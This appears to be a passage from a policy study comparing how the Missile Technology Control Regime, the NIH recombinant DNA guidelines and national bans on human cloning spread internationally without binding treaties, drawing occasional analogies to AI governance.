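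According to this second account, Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, wanted a strict treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The other governments objected that a missile treaty would offend the many developing countries that already resented the NPT for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to everyone else. They were more willing to form a suppliers' group, in which the countries that make a technology coordinate their export rules. They also opposed Perle's demands for tough enforcement, because they were already under American pressure in COCOM and did not want a second forum for it.

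Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* gives more technical reasons for avoiding a treaty. Negotiators wanted to stop the sale of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but not of anti-tank or air-defence missiles, which often help a country defend itself. The same components can go into either kind, so officials would have to judge many sales individually. A treaty, however, would need clear rules, and probably an international body to settle disputes and inspect factories. Its inspectors might expose the technology that governments were trying to protect. COCOM had already shown how much work such a body could create.

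These explanations are compatible, though Speier wrote the essay in the 1990s to argue against replacing the regime with a treaty. The informal route was only somewhat quicker, taking the seven governments more than four years, compared with about seven years for the NPT.

The seven governments spent eighteen months of that time on space rockets. European countries built launcher parts in several places, shipped them around Europe for assembly, and sent the finished rocket to French Guiana, and they did not want a licensing system to interfere. Restricting peaceful space technology could also damage relations with developing countries. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and the same factories can make space rockets and missiles. All seven governments eventually agreed to control space rockets as strictly as ballistic missiles.

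The seven governments reached a broad consensus in March 1985 and agreed to apply the controls before announcing them. France then delayed the announcement while it sought American concessions over a treaty creating a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where it tested its bombs. The seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987, although France, Italy and West Germany made no formal statement of their own.

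The American rules were an important template for the regime. Ozga reports that its restrictions were "virtually identical" to existing American ones. The State Department participant had also planned to start from COCOM's list, because licensing offices in the other countries knew its legal language. Common rules would prevent any of the seven countries from gaining a commercial advantage, but the push for them seems to have come from officials. The State Department account does not mention any American exporters asking for them.

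### The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram line

The regime consists of guidelines and an annex of controlled items in two categories.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their main subsystems (such as engines and guidance sets), and the factories that make them | Less sensitive items, mostly dual-use, such as propellants, structural materials and flight instruments |
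| Starting point | A strong presumption of refusal | Case-by-case review |
| When a government may approve | Rarely, and with binding assurances from the buyer's government. Never for production facilities, "until further notice" | At its discretion, with assurances about end use where needed |

The 500-kilogram payload threshold is roughly the minimum weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and the 300-kilometre range threshold reflects how close potential enemies are in the most compact regions, chiefly the Middle East. Bowen (1997) explains in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that fixed thresholds are a problem because a missile flies farther with a lighter load, so its advertised range doesn't settle which category it belongs in. China sold the M-11 as a 280-kilometre missile, but American officials replied that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and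 still carry over 500 kilograms.

In 1993 members extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any range that they believed the buyer intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This closed one gap but made decisions depend more on intelligence about the buyer.

The MTCR guidelines take effect only through each member's own law. The British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament in January 1990 that Britain did not seek to punish foreign companies that broke the rules (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 January 1990 vol 165 cc56-7W*).

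### How one application failed

In the regime's early years, an American company applied to provide missile technology and technical help to Pakistan. Nonproarchive's *Pages 12-14 from FCO 46-7508* (2023) summarises a confidential document from a British Foreign Office file about the case. The company would have provided staff and computing facilities as well as finished work.

A licensing officer first checks whether the item is in the annex. The annex covers design and production technology as well as hardware, so selling know-how instead would not have helped the company. American officials classed the application as Category I, so they started from a presumption of refusal.

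An officer then has to consider the buyer's nuclear ambitions, the purpose of its missile programme and how much the item would help. Pakistan was in a missile race with India, and the technology could have contributed to a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead. The United States refused the licence. A Category II flight instrument for an airliner would have faced no presumption of denial, and an assurance about its use might have been enough.

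Foreign firms were ready to offer Pakistan similar help, so the United States asked Britain to refuse any application for essentially the same items and use. Britain had no legal duty to agree. Its Department of Trade and Industry would have decided under British law after consulting the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. MTCR members routinely tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a buyer to try one supplier after another unnoticed.

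In the regime's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 licences, and the other members together reported refusing 13. The United States may have been stricter, or it may have received more applications or reported more of its refusals.

### How the regime changed national laws

The early rules depended on national laws that were often weak. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that companies in several member countries were helping Argentina to build a missile called Condor II. According to Payne's survey of European controls, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, France did not bring the regime into force in its own law until November 1990. More than 65 German companies are thought to have worked on Iraq's missiles.

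Congress responded in November 1990 with a law requiring sanctions on American and foreign companies that took part in trade the regime prohibited. Sanctions could cut a foreign company off from American government contracts and controlled technology, typically for two years. The Bush administration opposed the law. Senator Richard Lugar, discussing an earlier version, had asked whether allies would still share information about their own companies if that information could lead to American sanctions. Congress partly met such concerns by exempting exports that another member of the regime had approved. The law therefore put the most pressure on countries outside the regime and gave them a reason to join it or promise to follow its rules. By early 1994 the United States had used the law six times.

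In December 1990 the Bush administration also adopted a "catch-all" rule, which required a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew that it might go to a missile project of concern. The Commerce Department had resisted because foreign competitors would face no such rule. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at American forces and their allies, the United States urged other MTCR members to adopt similar controls. It had likewise adopted a rule of its own in the 1980s and then campaigned to extend it abroad.

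Germany adopted two catch-all provisions, set up a separate export office in 1992 and tripled its staff. It also restricted Germans' work on missile projects in many countries. Italy added the regime's list to its own control list, and the European Union later included the list in a binding regulation on dual-use exports. American pressure contributed to these changes, but the Gulf War probably mattered more in Germany and Italy, because it exposed how much their companies had sold to Iraq.

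China adopted rules similar to the regime's without becoming a member. In 1992 it promised the United States in writing to observe the guidelines, partly in exchange for an end to sanctions over M-11 technology sent to Pakistan. Bowen writes that China's actions repeatedly differed from its words, which he attributes partly to state export companies that operated with little control from above. In August 2002 China published its own missile export regulations, with a list that closely followed the regime's annex. It applied to join in 2004, but the United States objected to its export record, and China is still not a member.

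### Condor II and other programmes

Argentina's Condor II missile programme was the regime's first serious test. According to NTI, an American security organisation, the planned missile could carry 500 kilograms about 1,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the Falkland Islands from the Argentine mainland. Iraq agreed to provide over $3 billion, just over three-quarters of the cost, and Egypt acted as a middleman. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 companies contributed expertise. Argentina announced the end of the programme in 1990 and later dismantled it without flight-testing the missile.

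Bowen attributes this largely to the regime's embargo and American diplomatic pressure. NTI's account gives more weight to other causes. Iraq stopped paying in 1989, when Argentine inflation was reaching 40 per cent a month. By one estimate, finishing the missile without partners would have cost Argentina at least another $6.6 billion. President Carlos Menem also learned on a visit to Washington that his country could lose American credit if it continued the project.

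American criminal law also hindered Condor II. Federal investigators began looking into the network in 1986, before the regime existed. They later charged Abdelkader Helmy, who pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. One historian of the project thinks this case broke up the network. The regime probably made the missile slower and more expensive to build, but it seems unlikely to have stopped the project if Iraq had kept paying.

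The regime's effect on Brazil is easier to see. In March 1988 the Brazilian air force said it could not build its space launcher before 1992 because of the regime's restrictions on rocket parts. Officials have a motive to blame foreigners for a delay, and the project was also short of money. But American pressure led France to drop a plan to supply Brazil with rocket engine technology, so the programme clearly lost some foreign help. Brazil also cancelled two series of ballistic missiles.

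North Korea sold Scud missiles and the means to produce them to Iran and Syria, and it was already so isolated that sanctions did it little further harm. It tested its first intercontinental ballistic missiles in 2017. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025. Russia, a member of the regime since 1995, has fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine. The regime's guidelines restrict only members' exports, so they did not bar Russia from buying these missiles.

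*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a July 2020 New Paradigms Forum paper by an American official, argues that the regime's members have shown much more restraint than they would have without it. That is plausible for Western Europe, where several governments rewrote their laws. The strongest evidence against this claim comes from countries that had a supplier outside the regime or learned to make missiles themselves. A suppliers' group can delay such countries, but it becomes less effective as the number of capable suppliers grows.

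### Can a suppliers' club set rules for everyone?

India complained for years that the regime was discriminatory. Seven governments had written it in secret, and they kept their own missiles while restricting other countries' access to the technology. Soviet officials objected in 1989 that the regime did not limit transfers between members.

The regime's founders meant it to be exclusive. In 1990 Britain considered several ways to involve the Soviet Union, from support outside the regime to full membership, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 29-33 from FCO 46-8067* (2023). Soviet help could limit the spread of missiles, but members would have trouble sharing sensitive information with Moscow. Nonproarchive's *Pages 10-11 from FCO 46-8067* (2023) reports that the United States thought it would be awkward to admit a country still sending Scuds to Afghanistan.

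Speier replies to the critics that a worldwide treaty would probably make the problem worse. Countries without missiles would demand peaceful space technology in return for signing, as the NPT's members had been promised peaceful nuclear technology, and they could turn that technology into missiles. A treaty also tends to legitimise whatever it does not prohibit. If it banned missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, a company selling a 400-kilometre missile could cite the treaty against the MTCR's lower limit. During years of talks, governments might also avoid confronting their negotiating partners over bad exports, while sellers hurried to complete their deals.

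The regime soon faced demands for technology in return for membership even without a treaty, which weakens the argument that a treaty would have meant trading technology for signatures. In 1993 the Clinton administration stopped requiring new members to give up their space rockets and began to consider selling launch technology to countries that joined. Bowen compares this to the bargain in the NPT, and Speier himself condemned it as a concession to Brazil. A small group can refuse such a bargain more easily than a worldwide conference can, but only while it does not need new members.

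Many former critics and targets eventually joined the regime, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and, in 2016, India. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have wanted to join partly because membership helps to legitimise the long-range missiles a country already has. In 2002 governments also launched the Hague Code of Conduct, under which countries agree to show restraint over ballistic missiles. Any country can sign up, but the code is not a treaty, so it addresses the complaint about exclusion better than the one about enforcement.

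### The drone exception

Crewed aircraft can deliver nuclear weapons too, but the regime has never covered them. When the G7 announced it in 1987, an American official explained that the aircraft trade was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so comparable controls were not feasible. Few countries made large drones at the time, and the regime treated them like cruise missiles. A drone that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres therefore fell into Category I, even if it took off from a runway and returned like a crewed aircraft.

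By the late 2010s China was selling armed drones to countries that could not get American ones. The United States wanted to loosen the regime's limits on drone exports, but changing the regime's annex requires every member's agreement, which it could not get. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat many large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of refusal for aircraft like the Reaper, the main American attack drone. Critics warned that the decision would give other countries more ways around the rules.

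In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to trusted partners. In September 2025 the Trump administration went further and decided to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The United States made these changes without amending the regime's text, and other members can also reinterpret the rules for the weapons they want to sell.

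## Recombinant DNA guidelines that spread without a treaty

The MTCR's seven founders negotiated for more than four years. Safety rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, spread faster and with little bargaining between governments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Three years later about thirty countries had guidelines, many modelled on the American rules or on a British alternative, but no treaty on laboratory safety followed.

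### The fears of 1973–75

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. Researchers take a small loop of DNA, called a plasmid, from a bacterium and cut it open. They insert a piece of DNA from another organism and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA as it multiplies. Researchers hoped to use the technique to create bacteria that could make human insulin. Most used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

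The choice of host worried some scientists. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to modify *E. coli* with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. He postponed the experiment because he didn't know what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), the Academy's panel recommended a pause in certain experiments, guidelines from NIH and an international meeting.

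About 150 scientists attended that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to keep postponing the most worrying experiments and to resume the rest with precautions that matched the estimated risk. They had to guess at the risk because no recombinant organism had harmed anyone.

### The American guidelines

The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to NIH (1976). They prohibited six kinds of experiment for the time being. Researchers could not use DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms, copy the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or make plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species. They could not give microbes drug resistance that would undermine medical treatment, or release any recombinant organism outdoors. They also needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of organisms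 known to make harmful products.

Other experiments could go ahead with two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, P2 and P3 added equipment such as safety cabinets, and P4 required an isolated facility. Biological containment used organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and it had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain. EK2 was a weakened version whose recombinant DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving elsewhere, and EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals.

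Inserting an unsorted mixture of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. If the researcher first isolated one fragment that was at least 99 per cent pure and free of harmful genes, either requirement could drop by one level. Unsorted DNA from adult primates required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do that work.

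The guidelines called for high containment at first, with annual reviews that could change the levels as evidence came in. Researchers had to assess the hazards of their own experiments, and a committee at each institution certified the facilities. NIH's grant reviewers then checked the researchers' assessments.

NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could withhold funding from those that broke its rules. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to their own grantees. By 1980 the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any American institution that NIH funded for such research, even experiments that NIH did not fund. They also covered NIH-funded work abroad, although NIH could waive them if the host country had its own rules. The possibility of a waiver gave some foreign scientists a reason to want national guidelines, though probably a minor one, since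 most countries mainly funded their own research.

Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. Most followed them voluntarily, much as AI developers adopted safety frameworks before any law required them, though in this case a public body had written the rules. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, ranging from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* (Teichmann, 1983) attributes the failure partly to lobbying by drug companies and by scientists who feared losing the American lead. Even a 1980 bill that mainly required companies to report their activities to the government failed.

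Some local governments were less willing to wait. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, secured a moratorium on the work until the city had approved its own guidelines.

### The British alternative

Britain already had a suitable law, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covered companies as well as universities and was enforced by its own inspectors. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) to advise on individual experiments. From August 1978, regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the group and the safety inspectorate.

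| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | British system by 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors | Universities, public laboratories and companies |
| Enforcement | Loss of research funding | Legal duty to notify, with inspections under safety law |
| Choice of precautions | Detailed rules for each type of experiment | GMAG's advice on each proposal |
| Prohibited experiments | Six kinds | None specifically |
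| Main emphasis | Physical and biological containment together | Physical containment |

GMAG had eight scientific and medical experts, four trade union nominees, two management representatives and five public representatives. Companies feared that GMAG would leak their secrets. Members could sign confidentiality agreements, and those with a connection to a proposal withdrew from the discussion, but these withdrawals sometimes left the group without the experts it needed.

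Russell (1984) argues in *The International Politics and Operational Control of Potentially Dangerous Technology* that Britain's existing safety law made industry easier to regulate there than in the United States. American companies and scientists had also had time to organise against new legislation.

### How other countries chose their rules

NIH promoted its guidelines abroad from the start. It sent them to foreign embassies in Washington, and on the day of their release one of its officials left for Geneva to brief the World Health Organization (WHO) and other bodies.

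A survey by the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a federation of scientific bodies, found guidelines in 17 countries. Five had written their own, and the other 12 had based theirs on the American or British model. Eight of the 17 enforced the rules through research funding, four left them voluntary and only two had made them legally enforceable. Russell lists 32 countries that had guidelines or used another country's by July 1979. His list is a less reliable measure of adoption because it includes India and Iran, which apparently had no guidelines in use, and Austria, which had no recombinant DNA laboratories.

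Several countries borrowed from American or British guidelines. Brazil and Israel used the American (NIH) guidelines, and Denmark used the British ones. Australia took its physical containment rules from Britain and its biological containment rules from the United States. Hungary made the American guidelines legally enforceable, which Congress had declined to do. The Soviet rules also resembled the American ones, but added that offenders would be "legally answerable".

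This is stronger evidence of a national rule serving as a template than any of the treaty cases provide. Other countries might still have adopted rules without NIH. Scientists from several countries had attended Asilomar, and France and West Germany used its recommendations before they had guidelines of their own. NIH probably had more influence on what the rules contained than on whether countries had any.

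Scientific organisations did much of the work that diplomats do in treaty negotiations. The European Molecular Biology Organisation (EMBO) compared the American and British rules and warned against combining them, because a country could then pick the weaker parts of each. The European Science Foundation, whose members were research councils and academies, recommended the British model in October 1976. Many countries mixed the two anyway, but the foundation's committee kept their officials in regular contact, and representatives from the United States and Canada also attended its meetings.

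The same people often sat on several of these bodies. John Tooze was secretary of both EMBO and ICSU's genetics committee, and also worked for the European Science Foundation. Research councils ran most of Europe's national advisory committees and paid for much of the research. When their representatives agreed on a standard abroad, the councils could apply it at home as a condition of funding, without a vote in parliament. Vermeer treats shared norms among experts as an important condition for governing a technology, and in this case the experts also had influence over research funding.

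### The European Community's retreat

In December 1978 the European Commission proposed a firmer measure, a directive, which is a law that member states must carry out. Researchers would have to notify a national authority of all recombinant DNA work. Anything above the lowest risk category would also need advance approval, and the authority would have 90 days to decide. The Commission argued that bacteria can spread across borders and that funding conditions could not bind companies.

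British industry called the proposal outdated and objected that companies outside the Community would not have to follow it. British trade unions supported it and wanted similar rules beyond the Community. A House of Lords committee found the proposal too restrictive, and France and Denmark also opposed it. The Commission withdrew it, and in 1982 the member states adopted a non-binding recommendation to require notification of recombinant DNA work.

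Companies objected that the rules would put them at a competitive disadvantage, but they did not campaign for a worldwide treaty because it was easier to have the rules relaxed at home.

In 1986 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, published *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*. It extended the common approach from laboratories to factories and farms. Companies could grow low-risk organisms on an industrial scale with only basic precautions, while governments would review outdoor releases case by case. The text was non-binding and found no scientific basis for special laws on recombinant DNA.

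### Why laboratory safety never got a treaty

A treaty would have added little to the safety measures, and the main thing it could have contributed was enforcement. Teichmann thought in 1983 that countries could easily agree on precautions because their guidelines were already so similar. He expected enforcement to be the obstacle, since governments would not want an international body to have power over their laboratories.

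Most of the precautions were affordable. P1 required little more than the care that microbiologists already took, and public funders could pay for some of the rest, as Canada's Medical Research Council did. Scientists in several countries did complain about the cost of high containment, and European researchers had to lobby for a shared P4 laboratory in Heidelberg. But relatively few experiments needed such a laboratory, and the number fell as the rules changed.

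NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, twice in 1980 and again in July 1981, when it exempted most experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had helped write the Asilomar statement, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee rejected the proposal, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding but was much less demanding than the original.

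As estimates of the risk fell, a treaty became less attractive. A treaty on recombinant DNA based on the 1976 containment levels would have been out of date before most countries ratified it. With CFCs, by contrast, the evidence of harm grew, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits. Governments also worried about competition, so each relaxation in one country put pressure on others to follow. A British parliamentary committee, for example, feared that strict controls would drive researchers overseas.

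It is harder to judge whether the evidence justified relaxing the rules so quickly. Russell points out that the reassessment relied heavily on theory and that experimental evidence was never abundant. In 1977, the chairman of EMBO's advisory committee on recombinant DNA proposed a study that would put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and give the bacteria to as many as a thousand mice. EMBO supported the study, but the researchers finished it only in 1980, after NIH had started to relax its rules. However, laboratories around the world have since used K-12 for decades without causing a known outbreak, which suggests that the scientists were right about the most common experiments.

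No accident with recombinant DNA forced governments to reconsider. In 1978, smallpox escaped from a laboratory at Birmingham University and killed a woman who worked at the university, but the virus was not recombinant. WHO had already told the laboratory's head that it would not make his laboratory an official smallpox centre because its safety standards were weak, but had still given him $7,500 for his research. It had not told the university about these exchanges. An international body with a duty to inspect laboratories might have acted sooner. Even so, the accident did not lead to a treaty on laboratory safety, and an accident with a recombinant organism might not have led to one either unless the organism had spread abroad.

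A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, already covered deliberate misuse because it prohibits the development of biological weapons by any method. In June 1982 NIH's committee decided not to add its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because it considered the convention broad enough.

### Released organisms and the Cartagena Protocol

The consensus among scientists broke down when the work moved from laboratories to fields. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate biotechnology mainly under existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. In principle, officials would judge a new crop by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of how it was developed. Denmark passed a special law on gene technology in the same year.

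In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one on work with genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories and the other on releasing modified organisms into the environment. The rules applied because of the technique used, so a company that genetically engineered a crop to resist a weedkiller needed approval under the second directive, but a company that produced the same trait by conventional breeding did not. The Community had abandoned this kind of binding law a decade earlier, but now different national laws threatened to divide its common market, and many Europeans were more suspicious of modified crops than of bacteria in a laboratory.

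UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, helped produce a voluntary code for releasing genetically modified organisms, which countries without rules could use as a model. Many developing countries wanted a legal right to refuse such organisms, and in January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The United States cannot join the protocol because it signed but never ratified the parent treaty, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

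The Cartagena Protocol applies to living modified organisms that cross borders. Before the first shipment of seeds for planting, for example, the exporter must notify the importing country, which assesses the risk and decides whether to accept them. Modified grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a simpler procedure, largely because the United States and other grain exporters objected to seeking consent for every new variety. Organisms bound for a contained laboratory are exempt from the consent procedure if the importing country's standards permit the work. The treaty therefore leaves laboratory research, the subject of the 1976 guidelines, almost entirely to national rules.

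The protocol still affects American exporters, because member countries can apply their import laws to American seeds. Like the American port rules for oil tankers, these laws apply to foreign companies that want access to the market. Importing countries had no similar control over laboratory experiments, because a researcher in California did not need Brazil's permission to insert a gene into a bacterium.

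### Was laboratory safety too narrow a question?

Critics argue that scientists kept control by defining the problem as the accidental escape of organisms. Participants at Asilomar set aside deliberate misuse and gave little time to the ethics of altering living things. In 1979, after a two-year investigation, a committee at the University of Melbourne called for a halt to recombinant DNA work and a national debate on the wider ethical and social questions. Researchers dismissed its report. France created an ethics committee, but it considered only cases that the technical committee referred to it.

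In April 1979, ICSU's genetics committee held a conference in Kent that seemed to confirm the critics' suspicions. Only three of the 143 participants were journalists, and the organisers initially tried to stop them from reporting during the meeting. Well-known scientific critics of the work were absent. Russell quotes another scholar who described the committee as "in effect, a pressure group for minimal regulation", though he attributes its treatment of the press to political naivety.

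In the favourable view, Asilomar opened science policy to the public. In *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, Greenspon (2020) credits the conference with allowing the science to develop safely and helping to restore public trust. NIH held a public hearing before it issued the guidelines, and in December 1978 it added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. Britain gave trade unions and members of the public seats on its own advisory committee from the beginning.

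The claim about safety is difficult to test because, if most of the experiments were never dangerous, they would have been safe without Asilomar. The critics are right that the scientists' question was narrow, but its narrowness is also why so many countries could accept the same answer. A committee in Budapest can use an American test of whether a bacterium survives outside the laboratory without sharing American views on farming or human reproduction. Containment levels could not settle the disputes over modified crops, and later over national bans on human cloning, because those disputes involved values.

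### The NIH guidelines in 2026

The guidelines are still in force after many revisions. NIH (2024) added rules for gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A separate federal policy prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is, broadly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful.

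In September 2025, NIH (2025) announced a complete overhaul of the guidelines, and it released a draft replacement in August 2026. The draft would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms but drop genetically modified plants. Local committees could let one or a few members approve some lower-risk experiments, while institutions would have to post all incident reports online, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Public comments closed on 19 October. In its timetable, NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall 2026. The new rules would take effect six months after publication.

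NIH would still enforce the policy through funding. As its *Request for Comment* (2026) explains, the policy would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund. It would still not cover private companies without such money, and NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage voluntary compliance. A new American policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, since it covers only federally funded researchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend it to everyone.

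## National bans on human cloning and the treaty that failed

Laboratory safety never got a treaty, partly because governments saw little need for one, but many governments wanted a treaty against human cloning. Some already had national bans on cloning to produce children, and every speaker at UN talks in 2002 opposed the practice. The negotiations lasted more than three years but produced only a non-binding declaration, because governments could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research.

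### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from that animal. The nucleus holds nearly all of the animal's genes, so the egg can grow into an embryo that is almost genetically identical to it. Scottish scientists made a sheep called Dolly this way and announced her birth in February 1997.

Scientists could use a cloned human embryo in two ways. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place it in a woman's womb to produce a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days and then extract stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. Researchers hoped to use these cells to grow replacement tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

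Extracting the cells destroys the embryo. *The global governance of human cloning* explains that people who think human life begins at fertilisation regard research cloning as reproductive too. In their view, the scientist creates a human being and then kills it.

### National bans after Dolly

Austria already had an embryo law that implicitly ruled out human cloning when Dolly's birth became public. Denmark banned human cloning in 1997, and Israel imposed a five-year ban in 1998. *Variations and voids*, a survey of thirty countries, found that recent laws and regulations had only a ban on reproductive cloning in common. Seventeen of the thirty countries did not permit research cloning, while up to thirteen might. A 2007 United Nations University report found that more than 50 countries had banned human cloning, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. About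 140 UN members had no such law.

British officials thought they had banned reproductive cloning before they had. A 1990 law required a licence to create or use a human embryo outside the body, and the regulator said it would never license reproductive cloning. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all embryo cloning, argued in court that the law covered only embryos made by fertilisation, and a High Court judge agreed on 15 November 2001. The ruling removed both the barrier to reproductive cloning and the legal basis for research cloning, as Klotzko explains in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*.

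Parliament closed the first gap in less than three weeks. Ministers introduced a bill on 21 November, each house completed its debates in a day, and the bill became law on 4 December. The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) made it a crime to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years. Because the crime was the transfer, prosecutors did not have to prove why someone had made the embryo, and the Act did not restrict laboratory research. In January 2002 an appeal court reversed the High Court's ruling and brought cloned embryos back under the licensing system. British scientists could then clone embryos for research with a licence, but could not keep them for more than 14 days.

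European governments agreed on a regional treaty even faster than most of them passed national laws. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) opened for signature eleven months after the news about Dolly and prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another. The negotiators avoided the dispute over embryos by leaving "human being" undefined. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) leaves the definition to each country's law. The Netherlands declared that it interpreted the term to mean only someone who had been born.

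The protocol entered into force in March 2001, but many countries stayed out. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that have ratified it and nine, including France and Italy, that have only signed. Britain and Germany have done neither. In 1998 a British health department spokeswoman told the journalist Jeremy Laurance that British law already reflected the protocol's principles. The obstacle for Britain was the parent convention on biomedicine, which a country has to join first. That convention prohibits creating embryos for research, which British law allows.

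### A narrow treaty or a total ban

In August 2001 several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone human beings. RFE/RL reported that France and Germany wrote to the UN the same week to propose a treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they did not expect governments to agree on it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*. Supporters of international red lines for AI similarly hope to start by prohibiting what no government defends.

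That November, Germany's delegate told the UN's legal committee that only a binding rule could prevent dishonest competition among research institutions. The delegate also said that a narrow proposal gave governments a chance to act before irresponsible researchers did. The committee approved the start of work without a vote, according to the UN record.

The consensus broke down when delegates discussed what the treaty should cover. Spain argued for a total ban in a memorandum printed in the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002). It reasoned that reproductive and research cloning begin with the same procedure, so once laboratories had cloned embryos, officials could not reliably stop someone from implanting one. Spain also warned that people would take a partial ban as tacit approval of research cloning.

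France and Germany replied that a separate agreement could deal with research cloning later. Their proposal specified that banning one kind of cloning did not authorise the other, and it let countries keep stricter laws. The American delegate rejected this approach. *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, published by C-Fam, a group that campaigned against cloning, quotes the delegate as calling the production of embryos for destruction "an equal affront".

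Other delegations suggested compromises. One would have banned reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning for up to five years. Another would have let countries choose, when they joined the treaty, whether to accept its provisions on research cloning. Neither attracted enough support to end the dispute.

By late 2003 delegates were considering two rival resolutions. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries sponsored one that called for a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others sponsored a narrower one, which would have required countries to ban reproductive cloning but let each choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. On 6 November Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to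 the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

Most supporters of the narrow ban voted for the delay because it kept the total ban from coming to a vote. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year. Aschwanden reported in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that the United States and Costa Rica had hoped to force a vote on the total ban but apparently lacked enough support.

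The two sides were no closer in October 2004. The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, said that Britain would neither help negotiate a total ban nor sign one, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005). He offered British law as a model of how to ban only reproductive cloning. China accepted that the treaty could include rules on how countries regulate research cloning, and called this a major concession. The next month, delegates gave up on a treaty and took up an Italian proposal for a declaration.

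The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such conflict in research cloning can read this as permitting it. Russia supported the text in committee while hoping that countries would allow such research, but the United States read it as a call to ban all cloning. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that the Bush administration claimed a victory and that Britain said its research would continue.

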